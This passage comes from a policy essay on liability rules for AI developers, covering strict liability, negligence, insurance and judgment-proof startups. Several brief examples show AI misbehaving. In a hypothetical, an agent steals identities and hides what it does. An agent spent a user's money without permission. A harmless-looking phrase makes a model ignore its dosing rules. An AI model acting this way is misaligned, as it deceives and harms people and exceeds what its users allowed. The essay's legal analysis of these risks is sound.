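Analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have raised other objections. Solowey (2024), in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, opposed a bill that would have made AI providers liable for their customers' securities violations without the usual proof of the provider's state of mind. He argued that negligence depends on whether it would have made sense for the defendant to prevent the harm, and that blaming the toolmaker ignores this. His argument would still allow claims against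 developers who could have foreseen an injury. Cato's Juan Londoño (2026) also wrote a letter to the *Washington Post* on the subject, *Who Should Be Held Liable When AI Causes Harm?*

### Liability as an incentive for safety

Weil starts from the economics of pollution. A developer that does not pay for the harm its models cause will take too many risks, just as a factory that does not pay for its smoke will produce too much of it. Governments can tax carbon because a ton of it does roughly the same damage wherever it comes from, but nobody can put a similar price on a decision about training a model. Since people may be able to trace the resulting injuries to a particular AI system, Weil would make the developer pay after they occur.

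Weil thinks liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle on an acceptable level of risk before writing a rule, but under liability, a company that believes its model is safe can release it and pay little if it is right. He also sees a special need to protect bystanders, because they, unlike unhappy customers, cannot switch to a competitor.

Weil prefers strict liability because he expects courts to ask only narrow questions in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. He predicts that courts will likewise ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Strict liability would make the company consider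 both questions.

Weil gives the example of an AI agent that a user asks to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities by email and hides what it is doing. The user could not have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have stopped it. Weil thinks the developer should pay in such a case, and he helped design a Rhode Island bill that would require this.

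Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung worry that strict liability would discourage work whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer. Weil answers that the government should reward those benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. He argues that excusing developers from paying for harm is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one.

To illustrate his point with the formula, suppose that either new chatbot would give the public benefits worth 0.3 beyond the firm's profit, and that each injury does harm worth 1. The table compares the effort that would be best for the public with the effort an established firm would choose under different policies. The subsidy pays 0.3 if the research succeeds.

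| Policy | Effort on riskier chatbot | Effort on safer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the public | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| No liability, no subsidy | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Full liability, no subsidy | 0 | 0.25 |
| No liability, with subsidy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full liability, with subsidy | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The firm makes the best choice for both products only when it pays for the harm and receives the subsidy. But for this to work, the government must know how large the public benefit is and pay for it. Weil notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies, though he accepts that their targeting is disputable. Without a suitable subsidy, full liability would end work on a chatbot that the public would want developed, so Ramakrishnan's case for negligence still has some force.

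### Two proposals from product liability

Sharkey covers much of the same history as Ball and reaches the opposite conclusion. In her account, courts adapted well each time a technology created new dangers. The *MacPherson* ruling was a response to the spread of the car. Mass production later led courts to adopt strict liability for defective products, such as a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. The manufacturer could test its bottles and spread the cost of injuries through its prices, while the victim had little chance of proving what had gone wrong inside the factory. Sharkey expects courts to adapt to AI in a similar way.

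She shows that courts changed their rules, but not that the changes made products safer. The evidence for that comes mainly from the studies of medical devices.

Sharkey's more useful argument is that lawsuits can give regulators information about a product's dangers. Some of a drug's dangers appear only after the FDA approves it, when it reaches a larger and more varied group of patients than the company tested it on. The FDA has limited resources to monitor the 11,000 drugs on the market. Lawsuits can uncover hazards and push manufacturers to keep studying their products, and the FDA can use the findings to change its requirements. Sharkey thinks product liability could do the same for AI while regulators are still deciding what rules to write. Ramakrishnan is less hopeful, because fear of lawsuits can also discourage a developer from looking for dangers.

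Logue proposes a more radical plan in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026). Manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI systems, regardless of fault. He defends this on three conditions. The company must be able to prevent injuries more cheaply than anyone else, and it must respond to the cost. Consumers must be unlikely to protect themselves, which Logue thinks is true partly because health insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products. And the injuries that remain must be separate, insurable events.

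Logue does not extend the plan to financial advice, because a market crash can hurt every client at once and an AI adviser cannot insure them all against it. The same problem could arise with physical injuries from general-purpose models, since thousands of products may depend on one model and fail in the same way at about the same time.

### Whether exposure would stay moderate

The older studies support the case for AI liability only if liability stays below the very high levels at which Viscusi and Moore found less research. The formula shows why research might fall if we add that an established firm can withdraw its old product. After liability, the old chatbot in the example is worth 0.3 − 0.1*H*, so the firm loses money on it and stops selling it once *H* passes 3.

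From then on, the firm, like the startup, has no injuries from an old product to avoid, so more liability only makes the new product less attractive. Its effort on the safer chatbot rises from 0.2 at *H* = 0 to 0.35 at *H* = 3, then falls back to 0.2 at *H* = 6 and to zero at *H* = 10. The turning point depends on how profitable and how dangerous the old product is, so nobody can take the level that Viscusi and Moore estimated for manufacturers in the early 1980s and apply it to AI companies.

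Recent cases suggest that technology companies' exposure is growing. Meta and Google lost a negligence case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said that features such as infinite scrolling had addicted her to Instagram and YouTube as a child (R Street Institute, *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, 2026). In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not make a company immune from being sued. Mike Masnick objected on Techdirt's *section 230* page (Masnick and Beadon) that the law's main value had been to end weak cases early. If he is right, the ruling will raise *H* even for companies that win.

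Political support for liability is also growing on the right. Carroll (2026), in *The Hammurabi solution to AI*, recommends strict liability to conservative readers. Senator Josh Hawley's office describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).

None of this proves that AI companies would reach the point where research falls. Many victims may never discover that AI was involved in their injury, which keeps companies' liability down. Logue's plan would also control the size of payments by replacing lawsuits over physical injuries with fixed benefits modelled on workers' compensation. But it would cover many more injuries, so a company's total bill could still rise.

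Weil would deliberately raise companies' exposure to liability, with strict liability and with punitive damages for accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If a company abandons a project because it would have to pay for the full harm, he considers that desirable unless the project had large benefits for other people. This position is coherent but rests on economic theory. Weil cannot also rely on Viscusi and Moore to show that research would increase, because his proposals could take AI companies' liability well beyond the range in which Viscusi and Moore found that effect.

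### Liability in support of regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an important but secondary role, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. One of their reasons is that each company responds to liability based on its own estimate of its risks, so the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

The riskier chatbot, for example, injures someone with probability 0.3. At *H* = 1, a firm that knows this will not develop it, but a rival that wrongly puts the probability at 0.05 will choose an effort of 0.25. Liability then deters the careful firm but not the overconfident one. A safety rule can bind both, whatever they believe. Weil's answer is to require liability insurance, which would bring in an insurer with reason to be more cautious than the developer.

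Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law even after regulators arrive. Courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, which gives companies another reason to obey the rule. Companies also have a reason to do more than the rule requires, because obeying it does not guarantee immunity. Van der Merwe and colleagues are therefore wary of shielding every company that complies with regulation. An industry may also find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency.

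Weil replies that regulation would hold back at least as much innovation for the same reduction in risk. A regulator has to estimate the danger before release, while a jury can study how a system failed. He argues that rules are good at making companies adopt known precautions but poor at making them search for new ones, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. He would still use regulation where liability is not enough. For example, a developer may be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing its model, so he thinks some security rules and government help may be justified.

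Ramakrishnan has moved further toward regulation, in response to a change in AI rather than new evidence about liability. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for regulating AI through tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article he notes that they are now emerging, and concludes that independent experts or officials need legal power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks. He also considers strengthening liability, for example by making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not hired outside evaluators. He doubts that such measures would be enough, because a company would still have reasons to avoid learning about its own risks and could not pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

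Others now present liability as an alternative to regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but criticizes people on the libertarian right who use that position to argue against safety rules. Ball does not fit this description, because one of his compromises includes a regulator, and in 2025 he and Ramakrishnan wrote that a chief task of AI regulation should be to help the public understand the risks.

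### What regulators were already doing

The best reason to doubt that the older results apply to general-purpose AI is that other safety rules were already in force in the industries studied, including aircraft and medical devices. American aircraft makers need government certification for their designs, and van der Merwe and colleagues list civil aviation among the fields that combine regulation with liability. Studies of such industries can measure only what liability adds to regulation.

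Approvals in high-risk device categories rose after the *Riegel* ruling, but the Court shielded only devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, so patients still had that safeguard when they lost the protection of liability. If Congress shielded AI developers without creating a comparable review, releases might speed up too, but the public would have less protection against the dangerous ones. *Riegel* is a much better guide to Ball's proposal to offer limits on liability in exchange for regulation than to a shield without review.

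Without a regulator, liability could have a larger or smaller effect. The FDA keeps some dangerous medical devices off the market, which leaves less harm for lawsuits to prevent, so liability could improve safety more in AI than it did in devices. But the FDA also supplies information that makes lawsuits possible, including the public reports of device problems that predicted litigation in Galasso and Luo's data. If injured people and their lawyers have no similar source of information about AI, companies may have less to fear from lawsuits.

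Regulation may also have lengthened the delays in device launches. A manufacturer often needs a new FDA application before it can sell a redesigned device, whereas an AI developer can usually change a model without asking permission. Yet both might postpone an improvement for fear that a plaintiff would use it as evidence against them. The older data do not separate the delay caused by that fear from the delay caused by the approval process.

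Viscusi and Moore's study is a partial exception, because it covered manufacturers in many industries, including some that did not need approval before selling. The study has other weaknesses, but the presence of regulators is not a good reason to dismiss all of the older evidence.

The case for regulation has a similar gap. None of the main studies compared an industry that had only liability with one that had only regulation, so the evidence cannot show that regulators would do better. The rules that supporters of regulation want may also take years to arrive. Liccardo (2026) complained in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* that in May 2026 the Trump administration proposed federal vetting of AI models and then delayed the order. In November, Londoño (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress wanted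 stronger regulation but faced a possible veto. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to adopt safety protocols, which is much less than the FDA demands of a high-risk device. Meanwhile, judges have to decide who should pay in the cases before them, and the prospect of future regulation does not help them do that.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk people should accept in return for faster progress. Much of it, however, depends on questions that evidence could help to answer:

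- How much do AI companies expect lawsuits to cost them, and at what level would they cut useful research? Ball expects courts to keep expanding liability. Supporters who rely on Viscusi and Moore need the cost to stay below that level.
- Can developers make their models much safer without making them much less useful? If they can, liability could redirect research, as Weil hopes. If they cannot, it may mainly delay or prevent new products.
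- How often does AI harm people who have no contract with the developer or deployer? Ball's contract plan looks more attractive if such injuries are rare.
- How much of AI's benefit goes to people who do not pay for it? The larger that share, the more strict liability could suppress useful work, unless subsidies make up the difference.
- Does liability weigh more heavily on startups than on established developers, as Frazier fears, once customers' willingness to pay for safety is taken into account?
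- Do lawsuits lead AI companies to discover and reveal dangers, as Sharkey expects, or to avoid looking for them, as Ramakrishnan fears?
- Could a regulator recognize a dangerous model before release? Ramakrishnan's plan depends on outside experts being able to judge a developer's precautions, while Weil thinks the companies themselves are better placed to find the right ones.

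## Rich developers, startups that cannot pay, and insurers

Frazier fears that liability would burden small developers most. Economists who study dangerous industries have more often worried that the threat of a lawsuit may barely affect how a small firm behaves, because the firm can cause far more harm than it could pay for.

### The judgment-proof problem

The standard analysis, economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), starts from the observation that a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets.

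Suppose an AI product has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and $1 million of testing would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. For a firm that can pay the full damages, testing lowers the expected bill from $10 million to $2 million, so it spends $1 million to save $8 million. A startup with $20 million of assets can lose no more than that, so testing lowers its expected loss from $200,000 to $40,000. The startup does not test, because it would spend $1 million to save $160,000.

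The firm's choice also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, testing only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay. Under negligence, a firm that tests pays nothing if courts accept the testing as reasonable care.

| Firm's assets | Saving from testing, strict liability | Saving from testing, negligence | Does it spend $1 million on testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $160,000 | $200,000 | Under neither rule |
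| $110 million | $880,000 | $1.1 million | Only under negligence |
| $200 million | $1.6 million | $2 million | Under both |
| $1 billion or more | $8 million | $10 million | Under both |

Shavell therefore finds the problem less severe under negligence. This counts against Weil's preference for strict liability, but less for AI than in theory, because a developer may not know what testing a court would consider reasonable.

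A firm that cannot pay may also launch products that nobody should launch. If the startup's product would earn $500,000, the startup would launch it, because it expects to lose only $200,000. But even if the startup tested the product, the testing and expected harm would together cost $3 million.

The startup also won't buy insurance voluntarily, because 98 cents of every dollar it paid for $1 billion of coverage would go toward harm that the victims would otherwise bear.

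None of this applies to harm that a firm can afford to compensate. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) collects early accidents with AI systems, several of them small. An OpenAI agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot's wrong answer about a discount. A startup could pay claims like these, but if there were many, the legal fees alone might ruin it. The same company can therefore be too cautious about common, minor injuries and too careless about a rare disaster.

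### Small firms in dangerous industries

If liability matters less to firms with little to lose, dangerous work should move toward them. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this shift by studying the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980. They focused on illnesses that appear long after a worker's exposure, because the delay gives a company time to arrange its affairs to avoid paying.

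van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, describe the test. Ringleb and Wiggins ranked industries by how often workers encountered proven or suspected carcinogens. After potential liability to workers rose sharply, small firms entered the more hazardous industries at a higher rate. Ringleb and Wiggins suggest that large companies had handed their most dangerous tasks to small, specialized ones.

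The case of the pesticide Kepone fits that account. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted Kepone production to a small company run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that regulators fined the small company $3.8 million, when it was worth $32.

But small firms could multiply even if large companies handed no work to them. Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that when large firms have no advantage in production or safety, small firms can undercut them because they don't have to charge enough to cover the full cost of accidents. The result reverses if large firms are much better at preventing accidents, but this condition is hard to meet. When a firm doubles in size and spends the same on safety per unit of output, its total number of accidents must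 not rise.

Liability could either favour large AI developers or put them at a disadvantage. A large developer can test a model once and spread the cost over millions of users, but having more users also creates more chances for injury.

Shipping companies are a second example. When Congress was about to remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, some shippers prepared to put each tanker in a separate company. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage and take on the risk of a spill for at least ten cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers in US trade in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the rise came from the new law, because ten of the eleven years passed before it.

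Alberini and Austin studied toxic spills from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up polluted sites rose from 27 to 40. After accounting for the fact that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, they found that it made spills less severe. They also found signs that riskier processes had moved to small firms. A later version of their paper *Accidents Waiting to Happen* adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so the dangerous work may have moved to existing small firms.

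### What happened when Texas made drillers post bonds

Better evidence comes from a 2001 Texas law that required every oil and gas operator, including small firms, to post a bond, a financial guarantee that would pay for environmental damage if the operator could not. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to measure what followed.

The rule took effect between March 2002 and February 2003, as each operator renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare similar operators, some of which already had to hold a bond and some of which did not yet need one.

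The rule raised the share of operators leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points. According to Boomhower's online appendix, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of operators left in the year of the rule, up from 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7 percent. Output fell by about 5 percent among the smallest 80 percent of operators, but most of the lost production moved to larger operators with better environmental records.

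After the rule took effect, departing firms left behind about three orphan wells (wells abandoned without sealing) a month, down from about 16. Small drillers broke fewer water protection rules, while large drillers' record hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69 percent relative to drilling activity, or by an estimated 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures cover whole states, so they cannot show which firms became safer.

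This is strong evidence that small drillers had been counting on bankruptcy, but weaker evidence about what a similar rule would do to AI startups. About four-fifths of the Texas operators took in less than roughly $1 million a year, mostly from wells that produced little. When one of them closed, a larger firm could take over its wells. When an AI startup closes, an untried idea may be lost. Boomhower did not measure effects on innovation.

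The bonds did not end the practice elsewhere of leaving old wells to weak companies. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find that low-revenue American wells often pass to companies with lower revenue. The wells then produce about as much as comparable ones, but their new owners are less likely to seal them.

### Rich companies can limit their liability too

A wealthy company can also protect itself by placing a dangerous business in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent generally loses only what it invested. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution.

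Some regional appeals courts had already used a narrow rule, so the decision changed little for plants in those regions. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared those plants with plants in regions where parent companies had been easier to sue. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, and they made comparisons between plants with the same parent and between plants that used the same chemicals.

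In the five years after the decision, the newly protected plants increased toxic pollution of the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution did not come from extra production. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where a parent's protection from liability matters.

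The increase in pollution was much smaller than the changes in Texas. The Supreme Court changed only who would pay after a subsidiary failed, whereas Texas required every driller to find a guarantor for its obligations. Both studies still found that companies take less care when someone else will pay part of the bill. By analogy, an AI developer could leave its riskiest products to a thinly funded subsidiary or to an independent startup that buys access to its model.

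### When plaintiffs look for someone who can pay

Injured people and their lawyers know that a bankrupt company is not worth suing, so they look for a deep pocket, meaning any defendant with money and some connection to the injury. Galasso and Luo describe how patients sued DuPont over implants because it had supplied the implant maker, which was bankrupt.

Under joint and several liability, which applies in some states, a court can make one defendant at fault pay whatever the others cannot. If the $20 million startup had built its product on a rich developer's model, and a court found both companies at fault for the $1 billion accident, the developer could owe the remaining $980 million.

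The startup's $1 million of testing would then save the developer about $7.8 million in expectation. The developer might require the tests in its contract or run them itself. Shavell lists extending liability in this way among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem, provided the additional defendant has assets at stake and can control the firm that causes the harm.

Developers that provide models through an online interface have some of that control, but thousands of startups may use one model, and monitoring them all closely would be expensive. A developer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones can only raise its price for everyone or refuse whole categories of use. A startup offering medical advice might then lose access to the best models because other startups caused accidents.

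The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it at release. The person who runs a copy may be anonymous or have no money, and the developer may be abroad or may have had no part in the misuse. Victims may then have nobody to sue. If courts held a rich developer liable for what strangers did with its model, the developer could do little to reduce the risk after release, and its safest response would be to stop publishing models.

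### How much the largest developers could pay

The leading AI companies look far from judgment-proof. Anthropic reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion in its securities filing of 2 November, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the $1 billion of harm in the example would cost it less than a week's revenue.

But revenue is a poor measure of what victims could collect. The same filing showed a quarterly operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments are about 13 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which has little bearing on the company's ability to pay a claim.

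The commitments matter because injured people usually have no priority in an American bankruptcy and share what remains with suppliers and other creditors that hold no collateral. A developer that easily paid a $1 billion judgment might have much less money available to pay a far larger one, especially if the accident also drove away customers and investors.

Heavy obligations could affect a developer's behaviour even earlier. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution came from plants whose parent companies already had environmental liabilities or were close to financial distress. They suggest that such companies put their immediate need for cash ahead of avoiding later costs. A fast-growing AI developer with willing investors is not in distress, so the comparison would apply only if its funding became scarce.

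For most injuries, the largest developers are good targets for lawsuits and have reason to take liability seriously. Many startups are poor targets and have less reason to do so. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) argue in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that young companies selling AI legal advice can reach thousands of users cheaply but could not pay even a fraction of the damages if the same error affected many of them.

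The article also gives an example of the affordable legal help the public might lose if these startups closed. A traveller with a $50 claim against an airline will not pay a lawyer $500, but might pay $10 for AI help. Amir and colleagues want insurance to protect such customers without requiring a human lawyer to check every answer, which would raise the price again.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

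Insurance could reduce the gap between rich and poor firms, provided insurers will sell it. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the American industry, to exclude generative AI from general business liability cover.

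An exclusion of this kind matters most to deployers. A pharmacy chain may assume that its ordinary business policy covers injuries caused by its chatbot, and learn only after an accident that the policy excludes them. If the chain cannot buy separate cover, it has to bear the risk itself, persuade the developer to bear it, or do without the chatbot.

The largest developers have also had trouble getting insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. This would in effect make them their own insurers, an option most startups do not have.

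Some insurers, however, have begun to cover AI. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling insurance, backed by insurers at the Lloyd's of London market, for losses caused by faulty AI tools. The policy pays when a tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. This suits a chatbot with a measurable error rate, but is less useful against a rare failure that the original assessment missed.

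Pollution insurance shows how quickly such a market can shrink. After Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic sites in 1980, at least a dozen insurers came to offer pollution cover, and more than 40 formed a pool to share the risk. By the end of 1984 the London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had withdrawn. About eight pollution insurers remained worldwide, and only two covered heavy risks such as chemical plants, according to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*.

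### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance would make a startup pay for risks that it now leaves to others. Suppose the law required $1 billion of cover for the product in the example. A fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs, would be $2 million if the startup tested the product and $10 million if it did not. The startup would test, paying $3 million in total for testing and the premium, and would drop the product if it could not earn that much.

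This works only if the insurer can tell whether the startup has tested properly. If it can't, it must charge the same premium either way, and the startup saves $1 million by skipping the tests. The insurer expects that and charges $10 million. A company with $200 million of assets, which would have tested without insurance, no longer has a reason to. Shavell proves that, in general, compulsory cover improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they cannot.

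An insurer can examine a developer's test results, limit what the product may do and raise the premium after an accident. It has a harder time judging the quality of training or staff decisions. Shavell similarly noted that insurers can check for safety equipment more easily than monitor people's behaviour.

The premium may also keep useful firms out, since even in the favourable case it is $3 million, or 15 percent of the startup's assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can exclude firms with few assets from activities they ought to be allowed to pursue. A rule requiring $1 billion of assets would be cruder, because it would shut out even a startup willing to pay the full $3 million expected cost of its product.

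Bonds worked in Texas partly because regulators knew what the bonds had to cover. Every well eventually needs sealing, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Nobody knows as clearly what injuries a general-purpose model will cause. An AI bond set too low would change little, while a high one would require firms that no insurer accepted to deposit cash. Financing that deposit can cost a company 10 percent a year or more.

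A legislature could begin by requiring insurance for narrower products whose accidents insurers can count, such as the dosing chatbot. Requiring it for every use of every model while insurers are excluding AI would give insurers the power to decide which startups may operate. Weil's compulsory insurance might then restrict innovation more than the liability it was meant to support.

### Testing combined with liability

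*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes a remedy that does not depend on insurers. In its economic model, developers do not know how much harm an algorithm will do. The paper finds that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough by itself, but that if tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best result for society, even when developers cannot pay for all the harm.

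A variation on the startup example shows why. Suppose a product would earn $3 million but has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden fault that would certainly cause $1 billion of harm. A $500,000 test would reveal the fault.

The startup will not test voluntarily. If it released a faulty product, it would earn $3 million but lose its $20 million of assets, a net loss of $17 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of that loss is worth only $170,000 to the startup, while the test is worth almost $10 million to the public. If the law requires the test, though, a startup that finds the fault will not release the product, because it would lose $20 million to earn $3 million. Once the startup knows about the danger, liability for one-fiftieth of the harm is enough to deter it.

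The combination fails for a startup with only $2 million, which would still gain by releasing the faulty product. It also requires a reliable test whose result the startup cannot hide from a court. Those are serious limits for general-purpose models, but the proposal would burden small firms less than requiring $1 billion of insurance cover. It also partly addresses Ramakrishnan's fear that liability makes developers avoid learning about their risks, since the law would require them to test.

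### Why an industry average misleads

The same liability rule can push AI companies in opposite directions. Suppose two firms are each developing the riskier chatbot, and neither has an old product to replace. The chatbot would earn 0.5 and injure someone with probability 0.3. If each firm paid exactly 1 for the harm from an injury, each would choose an effort of 0.2.

Suppose that one firm is a startup that can pay only 0.4, and the other is a rich developer that expects to pay 1.6 per injury because plaintiffs also pursue it for harm that others caused. The startup chooses an effort of 0.38, and the rich developer chooses 0.02. The rich developer has almost abandoned the project, while the startup, which is less able to compensate anyone, is pursuing it with nearly twice the appropriate effort. A researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that liability was working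 perfectly, because average effort is still at the appropriate level of 0.2.

Viscusi and Moore's results came from large manufacturers, so they are a more plausible guide to an established developer than to a startup that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Their measure of liability, the cost of insurance, could also mislead in a study of AI startups. A startup that bought no insurance would appear to have almost no liability costs, whether its product was harmless or it expected to leave its victims unpaid.

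## Products that change faster than courts decide

Even a developer that can easily pay for an injury may have retired the model that caused it long before a jury hears the case. Galasso and Luo studied mass lawsuits over medical devices, which typically lasted about seven years. A developer that replaces its model once a year would release seven more in that time.

Because general-purpose AI changes quickly, verdicts arrive late, but faults are also cheaper to repair. The rapid change also makes the standard of care less certain and leaves little time to collect accident data.

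### Late verdicts and quick repairs

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends an adult dose for a boy in 2026, and in 2031 a jury awards his family $10 million because the developer skipped a test. By then nobody uses the model and the test may be obsolete, so other developers learn little from the verdict about the models they are building.

The threat of a verdict can still deter carelessness, because a developer decides how much to test in 2026 based on what it expects to pay later. Delay lowers the present value of that payment. If the developer's cost of capital is 10 percent a year, $10 million due in five years is worth $6.2 million today. For a startup whose investors want 30 percent, it is worth $2.7 million. Courts can offset part of this reduction by adding interest. Delay therefore reduces what companies learn from lawsuits more than it reduces their incentive to avoid them.

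Fast change helps when a product needs fixing. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct the dosing answers for every user at once. An aircraft maker cannot do this because thousands of other people own its planes. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds a danger, it issues a directive that owners must follow before they fly again. One directive on the tails of Beech planes was estimated to cost $2,400 per aircraft, according to Rodriguez in *Tort Reform & GARA*.

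Suppose a fault injures ten people a month, the maker owes each of them $1 million in damages, and the product has ten months left on the market. Fixing the fault now would save the maker $100 million. If the product is a hosted chatbot and the fix costs $5 million, liability gives the developer a strong reason to fix it. If the maker must instead modify 100,000 devices at $2,400 each, the repair costs $240 million, and paying the victims is cheaper.

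Retraining a model to correct one answer can change others, so the developer has to test it again. A company may also fear that lawyers will present a repair as an admission of fault. Federal courts reduce this risk by barring plaintiffs from using a repair made after their injury to prove negligence or a defect, though lawyers can use it for some other purposes. The bar does not apply to people injured after the repair, as someone could be if an old copy of the model were still in use.

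### Which year's standard of care

Courts often judge whether a company was careful enough by custom, meaning what similar companies usually do. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that this practice puts innovators at a disadvantage and favors companies that copy conventional technology.

Galasso and Luo's formula shows how large the distortion could be. Take the safer chatbot, which would earn 0.5 and injure someone with probability 0.05, and the old one, which earns 0.3 and injures someone with probability 0.1. Suppose courts excuse the old chatbot because it is customary but make the firm pay for every injury from the unfamiliar one. At *H* = 1, the firm's best effort on the safer chatbot is

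x∗ = (0.5 − 0.05) − 0.3 = 0.15

The effort would be 0.2 with no liability and 0.25 with liability for both products. A rule that would otherwise encourage safety research therefore discourages it if the rule relies on custom.

Parchomovsky and Stein's argument depends on a settled custom, which AI may not have. Refusing most medical questions could be normal practice when a developer releases a model and look primitive by the trial. In principle the jury should apply the standard of the release date, but expert witnesses will know about later methods. Companies that copy their rivals therefore get less protection than Parchomovsky and Stein describe, while innovators still cannot tell what a jury will accept. Ball's proposal to protect companies that follow written industry practices would reduce the uncertainty, but it would also restore the advantage for conventional methods unless someone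 kept those practices up to date.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider a more demanding benchmark for catastrophic harm. A developer would face extra penalties if it had not used a precaution that a comparable developer already used and that could plausibly have prevented the disaster. Companies would then have to track the precautions taken by their most careful competitor rather than a typical one.

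Courts also differ on whether a company should pay for dangers that nobody knew about when it sold the product. Under the state-of-the-art defence, a maker avoids liability if it shows that its product was as safe as knowledge or technology allowed at the time. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), New Jersey's highest court denied this defence to asbestos companies, reasoning that they could bear and spread the losses better than the victims. Most American courts accept the defence, according to Widener Law, and the American Law Institute's 1998 guidance bases liability for designs and warnings on foreseeable risks. *Torts v. Technology* (2016) argues that American law accommodates disruptive innovation, citing as evidence that it spares firms from potentially ruinous liability for unknowable dangers.

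Boyd and Ingberman (1995), in *Should 'State of the Art' Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?*, find that the defence's effect on safety depends on whether courts define "state of the art" by technological advancement or by customary practice. A developer that used the best available method of checking doses would pass the technological test, but one that merely matched its rivals would pass the customary test and so have little reason to do better.

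The alternative is to judge the product in hindsight, using what people know at the time of the trial. For example, a developer might release a model in 2026, and researchers might discover in 2028 that a harmless-looking phrase makes it ignore its dosing rules. The developer would pay under a hindsight standard whether or not it should have found the phrase before release, but under a foresight standard only if it should have.

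A rule that judges products in hindsight spares victims from proving what the developer could have known, and it gives the developer a reason to search for faults early. But if no practical search would have found the fault before launch, the rule only makes unfamiliar products more expensive to launch.

Courts can judge a product by what was known when it was sold or by what is known at trial. In a mature industry, engineers may learn little between the sale and the trial, so both standards usually give the same answer. In AI they could often give different answers, so the choice of standard matters more. A result from an industry where that choice hardly mattered is little help in choosing a standard for AI. Even when the standard is what was known at the sale, jurors know that an accident happened, which can make it seem more predictable than it was.

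### The long tail of light aircraft

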